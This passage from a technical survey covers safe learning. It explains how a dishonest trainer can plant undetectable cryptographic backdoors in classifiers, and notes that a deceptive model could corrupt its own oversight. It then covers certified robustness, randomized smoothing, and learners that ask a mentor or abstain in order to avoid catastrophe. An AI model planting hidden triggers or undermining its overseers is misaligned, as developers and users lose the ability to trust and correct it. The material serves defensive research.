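Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that finding such a trigger can be impossible in practice, even for a developer who can inspect the model's weights. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key to a hidden mechanism, called a backdoor. With the key, the company can alter any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it.

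One version works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check that changes the output when a valid signature is hidden in the input. Someone who can only query the model could compare it with the original indefinitely without finding an input on which they differ. Someone who reads the code might still notice the check.

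Another version hides the backdoor even from a person who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to certain simple training methods, including one for networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the training method exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

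These results also limit what anyone can certify. Suppose a training method produces perfectly robust classifiers, whose output never changes when someone alters the input slightly. If the method admits an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that looks the same but that a slight change can fool on every input. Any efficient procedure that certified the honest classifier would also certify the backdoored one, so an efficient procedure that never issues false certificates must certify neither.

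The theorem concerns a trainer who wants to deceive, and it does not show that ordinary training produces such triggers. It also leaves some ways to reduce the danger. The customer could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company used them. The customer could also add random noise to each input, which works if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the true labels have a suitable structure. For example, if the true answers are known to be a linear function of the input, one can compute the answer for x by subtracting the model's answer for a random input r from its answer for x + r. Neither r nor x + r is likely to contain the trigger, even if x does.

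Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that an attacker needs more control than the ability to slip mislabelled examples into the training data. If a training procedure Train can install a trigger rule from a set S of labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and obtain

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

where B reads off whether the backdoor fires on x. The function h recognises triggers as accurately as the backdoor itself does. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install in this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was hard.

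This is reassuring only if the defender already has labelled examples of triggers. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not provide them, and an adversary that has found no failures cannot provide them either.

### Describing a bad input without producing it

In the RSA-2048 example, the adversary could avoid factoring the number if it only had to write "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". Someone else would then have to work out what the model would do. Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task in this way, and *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* develops the idea. If A is the event that the description comes true in use, then

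P(catastrophe) ≥ P(A) × P(catastrophe given A)

Suppose the model has a one-in-1,000 chance of seeing the factors during deployment, and would then almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The product of these two probabilities is about one in 1,000, so the total probability of a catastrophe is at least that high, even though nobody has produced an input that causes one. The developer can penalise the model in training according to this product.

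Multiplying by P(A) also stops an adversary from unfairly beating a safe model with a description like "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone". Such an input is extremely unlikely for that model, so the penalty is close to zero.

The hard part is estimating the second factor. Nobody can sample inputs that contain the factors, so the estimate has to come from understanding how the model works inside. If the model contained a recognisable circuit for checking the factors, the adversary could switch it on and watch what happened. But training might produce a scrambled version of the circuit, and it is hard in general to tell whether two circuits compute the same thing. An adversary that can freely change a model's internals can also make a safe model misbehave, for example by activating the part that predicts what a hostile opponent would do.

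The overseer that makes these estimates is a strengthened version of the model itself, so the essay also considers the risk that a deceptive model might corrupt its own oversight before anyone noticed. The essay proposes using earlier versions that people still trust to check the model often enough to prevent this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which bases its estimates on a model's structure, has the related aim of training the model to lower those estimates.

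### Proofs that cover every input in a set

A proof covers every input in a set S at once, so it doesn't require constructing failing inputs. Someone must first define S and the property to prove. For an image classifier, S is usually every image within a fixed distance of a given image, and the property is that the classifier gives them all the same label. Nobody has a comparable definition of "causes no catastrophe" for a system that acts in the world. Christiano suggests using a slow, trusted model as the specification for a fast one, but then the slow model has to be right on every input.

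*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) divides the methods into exact and conservative ones. An exact method always decides whether the ball contains an input with a different label. At the time, exact methods could handle networks with up to about 100,000 activations, and only if developers had trained them in a way that limited what they could represent. A conservative method either certifies the ball or declines to, and it may decline even when the ball contains no such input.

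Many conservative methods use bound propagation, which works through the network one layer at a time and keeps a range for each activation. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and the inputs lie between l and u. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The outputs then lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The next step is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, and we can apply it to both ends of the range. If the range of the final output is entirely on the safe side, the proof is complete.

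The ranges are always valid but often too wide. For example, a tiny network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden units, ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(x + 1). Its output is the first unit minus the second, which is always 1, and a positive output is safe. Bound propagation gives a range of 1 to 3 for the first unit and 0 to 2 for the second, so the output range is −1 to 3 and the method cannot certify the network. The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two units as independent, although both depend on x. If x lies between −0.4 and 0.4 instead, the output range is 0.2 to 1.8, and the method can certify the network. In a deep network the excess width can grow from layer to layer, so the method may work only for very small balls.

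### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. It builds a new classifier g from any classifier f by adding random noise to the input many times and taking the label that f gives most often. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same label for every input within a distance of

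R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is

R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16

With only two labels, the proof finds the worst case among all classifiers that give label A with probability at least p_A around x, meaning the one that would lose that label soonest as the input moves. This classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of movement. After a move of length d, it still gives label A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No larger radius can be guaranteed without knowing more about f.

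Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling and has a small probability of being wrong. If all n noisy copies get the same label, the 3/n bound gives p_A ≥ 1 − 3/n at 95% confidence. With σ = 0.5, a thousand copies then certify a radius of about 1.37, and 100,000 copies a radius of about 2.0. Requiring higher confidence reduces the radius only slightly. If the chance of a false certificate must be at most one in 100 million, 100,000 copies still certify a radius of about 1.78. Over a million decisions with such certificates, a system would have at most a 1% chance of relying on a false one.

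Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. The certified share is the fraction of images for which the classifier gives the correct label throughout the ball.

| Radius | Correct and certified | Correct without any change to the image |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reports that by 2023 a method called DensePure had reached 77.8% at a radius of 0.5 and 54.6% at 1.5. (The essay gives these radii as 0.5/255 and 1.5/255, apparently a slip, since 0.5 on this scale equals about 127/255.) DensePure labelled 84% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 91% for the best classifier without a certificate, so certification still lowered ordinary accuracy.

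### Small perturbations and new situations

A radius of 1.16 is smaller than it sounds. Each colour value of a pixel runs from 0 to 1, and the radius limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to these values. A change of length 1.0 could move one value from 0 to 1, or move 1,000 values by 8 steps out of 255 each. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 1.16 spread evenly over all of them would move each by less than one step.

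Changes that a person would hardly notice can therefore fall far outside the ball. For example, if the image contains a sharp vertical edge between black and white, and a camera movement shifts that edge by one pixel, 224 pixels change completely. That is a distance of about 26, or 22 times the certified radius. Attackers can also rotate an image, stick a patch on an object or pick an unusual photograph. FAR.AI's essay cites evidence that resisting one type of change can make a system more vulnerable to another.

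Most catastrophes in use don't come from tiny changes to a familiar input. A driverless car that has never encountered an overturned lorry gets no help from certificates for photographs of upright ones. Its developers could calculate a new certificate for each incoming image, but that would show only that the label is stable under small changes to the image. If the classifier mistakes the lorry for open sky, it may do so for every image in the ball, and the certificate would then guarantee the wrong label.

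## Learning during deployment with a supervisor to ask

A human driver in a driverless car could tell it what to do about an overturned lorry, a case that certificates for photographs of upright lorries do not cover. Theorists call a supervisor whom the learner can ask what to do in the current situation a mentor. A mentor helps in Heaven or Hell because the learner can find out which action is disastrous without trying it. But a learner that asked about every decision would save the mentor no work, so a useful learner has to ask less and less often while staying almost as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, and give an algorithm that achieves it under stated conditions.

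### The mentor model

At each decision t, the learner receives an input x_t and either picks an action y_t itself or asks the mentor and takes the action π^m(x_t) that the mentor names. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the earlier survival chance μ_t as a function of the input x and action y.

The learner never observes its payoffs, because each payoff is a chance of survival, which can't be observed directly. It learns only from the mentor's answers. The mentor follows a fixed policy that need not be optimal.

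The August 2025 version of the paper uses the stricter, logarithmic definition of regret:

R_T = ln Π μ_t(x_t, π^m(x_t)) − ln Π μ_t(x_t, y_t)

If the regret is 0.01, the learner's chance of survival is e^−0.01 times the mentor's, or about 99% of it. The aim is subconstant regret with a sublinear number of questions, so that as the horizon grows, regret approaches zero and the learner asks about a shrinking share of its decisions.

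To act without asking, the learner has to apply old advice to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that permits this local generalization:

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

Each input consists of n numbers, ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs, and L is a constant. The first payoff is for following the mentor's advice about x on input x, and the second is for following the mentor's advice about x′ on input x. For example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably harmless too.

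When the mentor always picks the safest action, the assumption follows from the more familiar one that each action's payoff changes by at most L times the distance between inputs. The mentor's advice for x′ is at least as good at x′ as any other action. Between x′ and x, the payoffs of that advice and of the best action at x each change by at most L‖x − x′‖, so at x the advice for x′ is at most 2L‖x − x′‖ worse than the best action.

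Suppose the usual action in the running example is certain to cause a catastrophe on a dangerous input, while the mentor's action there carries no risk. The left side of the inequality is then 1 for every x′ on which the mentor takes the usual action, so the dangerous input must be at least 1/L away from every such x′. Local generalization therefore rules out dangerous inputs that are almost identical to ordinary ones.

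How realistic this assumption is depends on which numbers describe the input. If the risk from a spot jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails when one of those numbers is the spot's size. It may still hold for a description that places spots on opposite sides of 3 mm far apart. Plaut and colleagues point out that the learner doesn't need access to such a description or to L. It only needs the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant one it has asked about.

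### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

Even with local generalization, no learner that asks a sublinear number of questions is safe in every environment. In the worst case its chance of survival goes to zero as T grows, although the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The difference between the two chances therefore goes to 1, and the regret by the logarithmic definition grows without limit. If Q is the largest expected number of questions, the worst-case regret is at least of order

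L × √(T / (Q + 1))

In the proof, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner has two actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the interval into f equal sections and flip a coin for each one to decide which action is right there. The right action is perfectly safe throughout the section. The wrong action is equally safe at the edges, but its payoff falls linearly towards the middle, where it reaches 1 − L/(2f). Because the two actions are equally safe at the edges, the right action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization, and the learner can't use an answer about one section to work out the right action in another.

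In a section where it has never asked, the learner can only guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. A wrong guess costs L/(4f) on average, so the regret over T decisions is about

(T/2) × L/(4f) = LT/(8f)

The number of sections, f, must be large enough that the learner cannot ask about most of them, but small enough that the wrong guesses add up to a large regret. With f = T the regret would be only about L/8, however long the horizon. Plaut and colleagues choose f = √(QT), which lies between the number of questions, Q, and the number of decisions, T.

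If L is 1 and the learner asks √T questions, it asks 100 questions in 10,000 decisions. There are 1,000 sections, and the learner has about a 32% chance of survival. Over 100 million decisions, it asks 10,000 questions, there are a million sections, and its chance of survival is about 4 in a million. In the longer deployment, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe only once in 4 million times on average, less often than a decision in the running example, but the learner makes about 50 million wrong guesses.

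The mentor's policy in this construction is extremely complicated because it may switch actions at every boundary, and the number of boundaries grows with T. Limiting the policy's complexity is one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but it only works with local generalization. Suppose the mentor takes one action everywhere except in a single secret section, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With a million decisions, 100 questions and 10,000 sections, the learner has at most about a 1% chance of asking in the secret section, and about 100 inputs will fall there. A catastrophe is almost certain, even though the mentor's policy is very simple.

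### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

The algorithm works when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions. Policies that switch actions once, at some threshold, have d = 1. A finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are somewhat random, meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of errors an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.

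The learner fixes a small number ε in advance and takes the following steps at each decision:

1. Choose a policy by exponential weights from a finite list that approximates the whole class, and see which action it proposes.
2. With probability p = 1/√(εT), ask the mentor and reduce the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
3. Look through the recorded inputs on which the mentor took the proposed action. If even the nearest is more than ε^(1/n) from the current input, ask the mentor, take the mentor's action and record the answer.
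4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The first two steps limit the number of errors. With M policies in the list, the proposals differ from the mentor's actions at most about

(ln M) / p² = Tε ln M

times, plus a small allowance for the approximation. Step 3 limits the cost of each error. Whenever the learner acts on its own proposal, the mentor took the same action on an input no more than ε^(1/n) away, so by local generalization the payoff is at most Lε^(1/n) below the mentor's. Ignoring logarithms and the size of the class, the regret is therefore at most the product

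Tε × Lε^(1/n)

When ε^(1/n) is below 1/L, the learner asks the mentor about the dangerous input described above instead of taking the usual action, because every input on which the mentor took that action is too far away.

A smaller ε reduces the regret but increases the number of questions. The random questions in step 2 number about √(T/ε). In step 3, questions that follow a correct proposal must concern inputs at least ε^(1/n) apart if the mentor's answer is the same, and only about 1/ε such inputs fit into an n-dimensional space of fixed size. Questions that follow a wrong proposal can be closer together, but there are no more of them than there are wrong proposals. Plaut and colleagues set ε = T^(−2n/(2n+1)), which gives

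regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The table works this out for a million decisions, with L = 1 and without constants and logarithms.

| | n = 1 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the learner asks | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Errors | 100 | 1.9 |
| Largest cost of an error | 0.0001 | 0.27 |
| Regret | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Questions | 100,000 | 720,000 |

In ten dimensions, the learner asks about most decisions and makes only about two errors. Those errors can be severe, though, because it has to treat distant inputs as familiar. Its guaranteed chance of survival is about 60% of the mentor's.

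In both columns, the regret equals the square of the share of decisions on which the learner asks, and the formulas imply this for every n and T. A regret of 0.01 therefore requires asking about a tenth of all decisions, whatever the dimension. The horizon at which a tenth is enough grows with the dimension, from 10^6 decisions for n = 1 to 10^10 for n = 2 and 10^42 for n = 10.

The factors left out of the table also matter. The full regret bound is proportional to

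(dL / (σμ₀)) × ln T

where μ₀ is a lower limit on the mentor's payoff for any input. For a million decisions, the logarithm alone raises 0.01 to 0.14. A class with a VC dimension of 10 raises it to 1.4, which guarantees only a quarter of the mentor's chance of survival. Questions also cost money. If each decision is worth 1, as in the running example, and an answer costs more than 10, then 100,000 answers cost more than the whole deployment can earn.

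Total regret goes to zero as the horizon T grows, but within a single deployment, total regret against a perfectly safe mentor can only rise. The final total is lower for a longer horizon because the learner knows T in advance and is stricter about what counts as familiar when T is larger. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without a known horizon can work in phases, each twice as long as the last. The bounds for all the phases then add up to a constant, which can be small but does not go to zero. If the first phase lasts a million decisions and n = 1, the sum is about 0.05 for a deployment of any length, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

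For inputs on a line, another algorithm by Plaut and colleagues has a bound with explicit constants, even when an adversary picks every input. It divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, asks once in each bucket it encounters and reuses the answer there. After T/g decisions in a bucket, it splits the bucket in half and asks again if a half contains no earlier question. Only buckets in which the mentor's policy changes can lead to errors. Suppose that the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the policy changes once, L is 1 and g is 20,000. Over a million decisions, a bucket serves at most 50 decisions before it splits, so the errors cost at most

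50 × (1/20,000) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.005

The learner queries the mentor at most 100,000 times, and if the mentor is perfectly safe, the learner survives with probability at least about 99.5%. In standard online learning, an adversary can force any number of errors on such a problem by choosing inputs ever closer to the threshold. The adversary can still cause errors here, but local generalization ensures that errors near the threshold do little harm.

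### Earning rewards when some moves are irreversible

The learner described so far aims only to survive. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues add rewards between 0 and 1 and let each action affect the next situation. The environment is a Markov decision process, possibly with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, and the learner never restarts.

Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the learner's when both start in the same way and each then follows its own path. If the mentor reaches heaven and the learner reaches hell, the regret is T − 1. Unlike Liu and Su's measure, this one counts all the reward lost to an irreparable error. Local generalization now applies to the transitions between states. If the learner follows the mentor's advice for a similar state, the probabilities of the next state change in total variation by at most L times the distance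 between the two states.

The proof consists of three reductions, each of which uses a solution to one problem to solve a harder one.

1. Take an online learner that normally sees the right answer after every decision. Let it ask the mentor at random, k times on average, and learn only from those answers. If its regret over k decisions was at most R(k), its regret over T decisions is at most (T/k) × R(k). When some policy in the class always agrees with the mentor, R(k) grows at most logarithmically, so the learner makes about T/k errors.
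2. Add the rule that the learner asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than a distance ε away. The regret for catastrophes is then at most Lε times the number of errors, and the rule adds about 1/ε^n questions.
3. Use the same learner, without any change, to earn rewards. Its regret in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophes.

The third reduction is surprising because in many environments a learner could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful. It works because the learner never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them. Its guarantee therefore holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, which lets Plaut and colleagues choose payoffs that reflect how likely the learner is to end up in particular states.

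They write the regret as the expected value of two sums:

Σ [r(s_t^m, π^m(s_t^m)) − r(s_t, π^m(s_t))] + Σ [r(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − r(s_t, a_t)]

Here r is the reward, s_t^m is the state the mentor would have reached by step t, s_t is the learner's state and a_t is the learner's action. The first sum measures how much worse the learner's states are, and the second how much worse its actions are in those states. The regret for catastrophes limits how far the probabilities of the learner's states can drift from the mentor's at each step. Since no reward exceeds 1, the first sum is at most T times that regret. If rewards satisfy local generalization too, the second is at most that regret once more. (A variant of the proof does without this condition on rewards.)

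With the right choice of k and ε, the final bounds, up to logarithms and other factors, are

regret for catastrophes: T^(−1/(2n+2))

regret in reward: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

For a million decisions in one dimension, the regret for catastrophes is about 0.03, the learner's reward falls about 32,000 short of the mentor's, and the learner asks about 32,000 questions. In ten dimensions, the regret for catastrophes is about 0.53, and the reward shortfall and the number of questions are each about 530,000.

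The exponents differ from those of the earlier algorithm because the new settings trade some safety for fewer questions. The reductions also allow safer settings. With n = 1, k = 100,000 and ε = 0.0001, the learner makes about 10 errors, each adding at most 0.0001 to its regret for catastrophes. The total is at most about 0.001, a tenth of the earlier bound, for about the same number of questions.

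### Learners with a list of possible environments

A learner can also decide when to ask by Bayesian reasoning about which environment it might be in. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for such a learner in environments with traps. The learner has N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour, and there are finitely many states and actions. The advisor must be "sane", which means that they never take an action that lowers the value still obtainable in the long run, and that in every state they take an optimal action with at least some fixed probability.

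The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, since a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the learner delegates the action to the advisor and updates its beliefs on what it observes. It discards hypotheses that have become too improbable.

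Kosoy uses discounted rewards, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon, where γ is the discount factor. As γ approaches 1, the total regret is of order (1 − γ)^(−3/4) and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). For a horizon of a million, these expressions are about 32,000 and 32. The regret is of the same order as in the 2025 extension with n = 1, but at this horizon the learner calls on the supervisor about a thousandth as often.

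This comparison leaves out the number of hypotheses, N. Both bounds scale with N^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten hypotheses, so the number of delegations rises to about 1,000 and the regret bound reaches a million. Since a million is also the largest possible loss, the regret bound is uninformative unless the horizon is much longer.

Kosoy's result is stronger in another respect, because Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy. The learner can still approach the best possible performance when the advisor chooses badly most of the time, as long as the advisor avoids traps and sometimes chooses well. If the environment has no traps, even an advisor who acts at random can be sane. Plaut and colleagues compare their learner only with its mentor, so their guarantee does not imply any improvement on a mediocre mentor.

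Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also combine Bayesian inference with questions to a mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, most work of this kind addresses only safety, and any guarantees of reward leave out losses from earlier errors, as Liu and Su's measure does.

Bayesian methods need a list of hypotheses that includes the true environment, or something close to it, and the updated beliefs must be feasible to compute. A short list makes the computation easy but is unlikely to include an accurate description of a city street or a hospital ward. Plaut and colleagues avoided Bayesian inference for this reason, though they think abandoning it would be premature.

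In 2019, Maillard and colleagues published an algorithm that assumes a finite number of states and uses neither Bayesian inference nor distances between inputs. The learner asks for help by requesting trial runs from its current state. According to Plaut and colleagues, the regret bound depends on roughly how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both the regret and the number of trial runs grow in proportion to T. The algorithm may therefore suit environments where irreversible errors are mild, but its bound weakens as those errors become more severe.

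### How realistic the assumptions are

A learner that copies an unsafe mentor is unsafe, even with zero regret. If the mentor causes a catastrophe in one of every 10 million decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions is nearly 10%. Plaut and colleagues reply that many high-stakes systems already work alongside a suitable person, such as a doctor who oversees a surgical robot or a backup driver in a car.

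This is convincing for decisions that can wait, but a car may need an answer within a second. In the model, the mentor always answers in time and never gets tired or distracted. A car that needs help with a tenth of its decisions would be of little use to its driver, and if it needs help only once a month, the driver may not be watching the road when it does.

The learner must also recognise unfamiliar inputs reliably. In the running example, suppose it fails to recognise 5% of the dangerous inputs and each failure causes a catastrophe. With one dangerous input expected in a million decisions, the chance of catastrophe over those decisions is about 5%. To keep that chance to 1%, the learner must recognise 99% of dangerous inputs. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need the learner to recognise about 300 dangerous inputs without a miss, by the 3/n bound, and those inputs would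 have to resemble the ones that occur in use.

Plaut and colleagues argue that noticing an unfamiliar input is easier than finding a description of the world in which local generalization holds. Many researchers work on detecting inputs that differ from the training data, but nobody knows whether the standard detectors measure distance in a way that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues also acknowledge that perfect detection remains a major open problem. The lack of a perfect detector seems the most serious objection, because the proofs don't allow for detector errors.

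The bounds are also weak when inputs have many dimensions. With n = 1,000 dimensions, which is small for an image, the 2025 bound allows the learner to ask about up to 99.3% of a million decisions. Plaut and colleagues explain that a learner that starts with no data has to cover the whole input space with questions, and the number needed grows exponentially with n. They expect the bounds would improve considerably if the learner started with a set of recorded mentor decisions.

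They also note that Ortner and Ryabko obtained a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for environments where the learner can recover from any error. This suggests that the weakness comes from having infinitely many states, not from the risk of catastrophe. Both results are upper bounds, so a better algorithm may exist.

Computation is also an obstacle, because the learner has to update a weight for every policy in a list that can have up to (41/ε)^d entries, or about 10^56 for a million decisions with n = 1 and d = 10. Plaut and colleagues point to methods that avoid such lists in standard online learning and hope to adapt them, but say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. A developer could already replace the list with a neural network and the exact distance with an ordinary detector. That system would ask for help in unfamiliar situations, as the algorithm does, but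 the theorems would not apply to it.

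## Learning during deployment by declining to act

A learner without a mentor can learn how to handle an unfamiliar input only by trying something, but it may have a safe way to do nothing. A delivery robot can stand still, and a diagnostic program can leave a scan for the radiologist. Liaw and Plaut study this case because there may soon be too many AI systems for each to have a human supervisor, and because a system may have to behave safely while it waits for help.

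### A choice between committing and abstaining

In their model, the system already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions. At each decision it receives an input x, which consists of n numbers, and either commits, which means following the policy, or abstains. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing earns r(x) plus random noise, where r(x) is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The inputs are independent draws from one unknown distribution. Two assumptions restrict r:

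r(0) > 0

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

The first assumption means that the policy is good at one familiar point, the origin. The second limits how fast the average reward can change with the input to a rate L, so committing at a distance D from the origin loses less than LD on average. The learner sees a reward only when it commits, so it learns nothing by abstaining, whereas a learner that asks a mentor does learn something. Its regret is how much less reward it earns than a policy that commits exactly when r(x) is positive.

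The model fits the running example only if dangerous inputs look different from ordinary ones. If any ordinary decision can turn into a catastrophe by chance, the average reward at the familiar point is −4, which violates the first assumption. If dangerous inputs do look different and L is 1, they must be 5 million units from the familiar point, because the reward falls by 5 million on the way.

### Why caution is necessary, and where it fails

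Suppose that the inputs have an infinite expected distance from the familiar point and that r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖. A learner that commits on its first input x₁, whatever it is, could have earned 0 by abstaining, so its regret from that decision is at least L‖x₁‖ − 1. Later decisions cannot reduce the regret. Therefore

E[regret] ≥ L × E‖x‖ − 1 = ∞

The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is one such input distribution. In its standard form, half of all inputs lie within 1 of zero, where committing is right if L is 1, and the other half make the average infinite. The proof also covers learners that abstain for a fixed number of rounds before their first careless commitment, and those that make it only with some constant probability. The result does not apply to algorithms for heavy-tailed bandits, but only because they assume finite average rewards.

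Caution does not help if every input is far from the origin. Suppose the learner makes T decisions, all on inputs at distance T, and r(x) is equally likely to be 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖. The learner gets no evidence about which is true until it commits. Committing carries an even chance of losing LT − 1 on that decision, while never committing carries an even chance of missing a total gain of T. Expected regret is therefore at least the smaller of (LT − 1)/2 and T/2, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. With L = 1 and a million decisions, the regret is about half a million, as in Heaven or Hell.

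This construction moves the inputs further from the familiar point as the horizon grows. If the distribution stays fixed instead, a growing region around that point eventually contains almost all inputs.

### An algorithm with a trusted region

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm uses such a region:

1. Before the first decision, divide the input space into cubes with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). Trust every cube that comes within a distance of ln T of the familiar point.
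2. If an input falls outside the trusted cubes, abstain.
3. If it falls inside one, take the average reward m from the k earlier commitments in that cube. Abstain if m + γ + L√n × w is negative. Here γ is a margin for noise, which is infinite when k = 0 and then shrinks as 1/√k. The last term allows for differences within the cube.
4. Otherwise commit, and add the new reward to the cube's average.

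Inside the region, the learner commits unless the evidence shows that committing is harmful. For a million decisions in one dimension, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 cubes. If L is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, γ is about 10.6/√k. The learner then stops committing after two tries in a cube where the average reward is −10. If the average is −2, it stops after 29 tries, losing about 58 in total.

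A single commitment loses at most about L ln T on average, or 13.8 in this case. The region can contain a catastrophe as large as the one in the running example only if L is above about 360,000. L could quite possibly be that large if the input is described poorly. Suppose the familiar point is a camera image of an empty road, and an image of the same road with a child on it is 10 units away. If driving on when the child is there causes a loss of 5 million, L is at least 500,000, and the algorithm would treat the second image as safe to try.

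The regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region, and the second is the gain the learner may miss by abstaining outside it. For any fixed distribution the probability in the second term goes to zero, so the regret is sublinear. How fast it does so depends on the tails. With Cauchy inputs, 4.6% of a million inputs fall outside the region, and the share shrinks only as 1/ln T. With normally distributed inputs of variance 5, practically none do.

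The first term is a bigger problem. Because no gain exceeds 1, a learner that always abstains has regret of at most T. Ignoring L, σ and constants, the first term falls below T only after about 24 million decisions in one dimension, 10^20 in two and 10^390 in ten. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that the bound is most meaningful in few dimensions. They also point out that the algorithm ignores useful evidence, since a commitment in one cube gives information about neighbouring cubes, and a cube that turns out well could justify extending the region. The algorithm also requires the values of L and σ in advance.

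Simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 decisions compared the cautious algorithm with always committing, always abstaining and a standard bandit algorithm that explores without caution. When the reward for committing was 1 everywhere, both learning algorithms did well. When the reward was 1 − |x|, the standard algorithm still did well with normal inputs, because extreme inputs were so rare. With Cauchy inputs it did terribly, while the cautious algorithm learned where to commit. Always abstaining was safe with Cauchy inputs but gave up a reward of about 0.28 per decision, or 140,000 over the longest run.

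At these horizons the theoretical bound is still above T, so the algorithm did better than the theorem guarantees. However, the simulated rewards satisfied the theorem's assumptions exactly, so the results provide little evidence about systems for which nobody knows how fast the reward can change.

### Staying close to a baseline's reward

Other researchers use a default action to protect a minimum income. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what the current version would have earned. The learner has a default action with average reward μ₀ and K alternatives, and all the average rewards lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must satisfy

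μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

at every time t, where μ(a_s) is the average reward of the action chosen at time s, and α is 0.1 for this company.

The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget, and each use of the default adds αμ₀ to it. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, finds the action with the highest optimistic estimate. It takes this action only if a pessimistic estimate of the budget would stay at or above zero, and otherwise takes the default. Up to logarithms, its regret is at most

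√(KT) + K/(αμ₀)

With ten alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a million decisions, the two terms are about 3,200 and 200. A learner that built up its whole budget before trying anything new would have a bound of about 63,000. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the order of the bound by more than a logarithmic factor.

The proof limits how often the learner falls back on the default when a better action exists. In the simulated case, the default earns 0.5 on average, one alternative earns 0.6 and three earn 0.4. With δ = 5%, the learner takes the default at most about 275,000 times in a million decisions, and at most about 358,000 times in 100 million. If the default is the best action, the learner may use it forever without regret.

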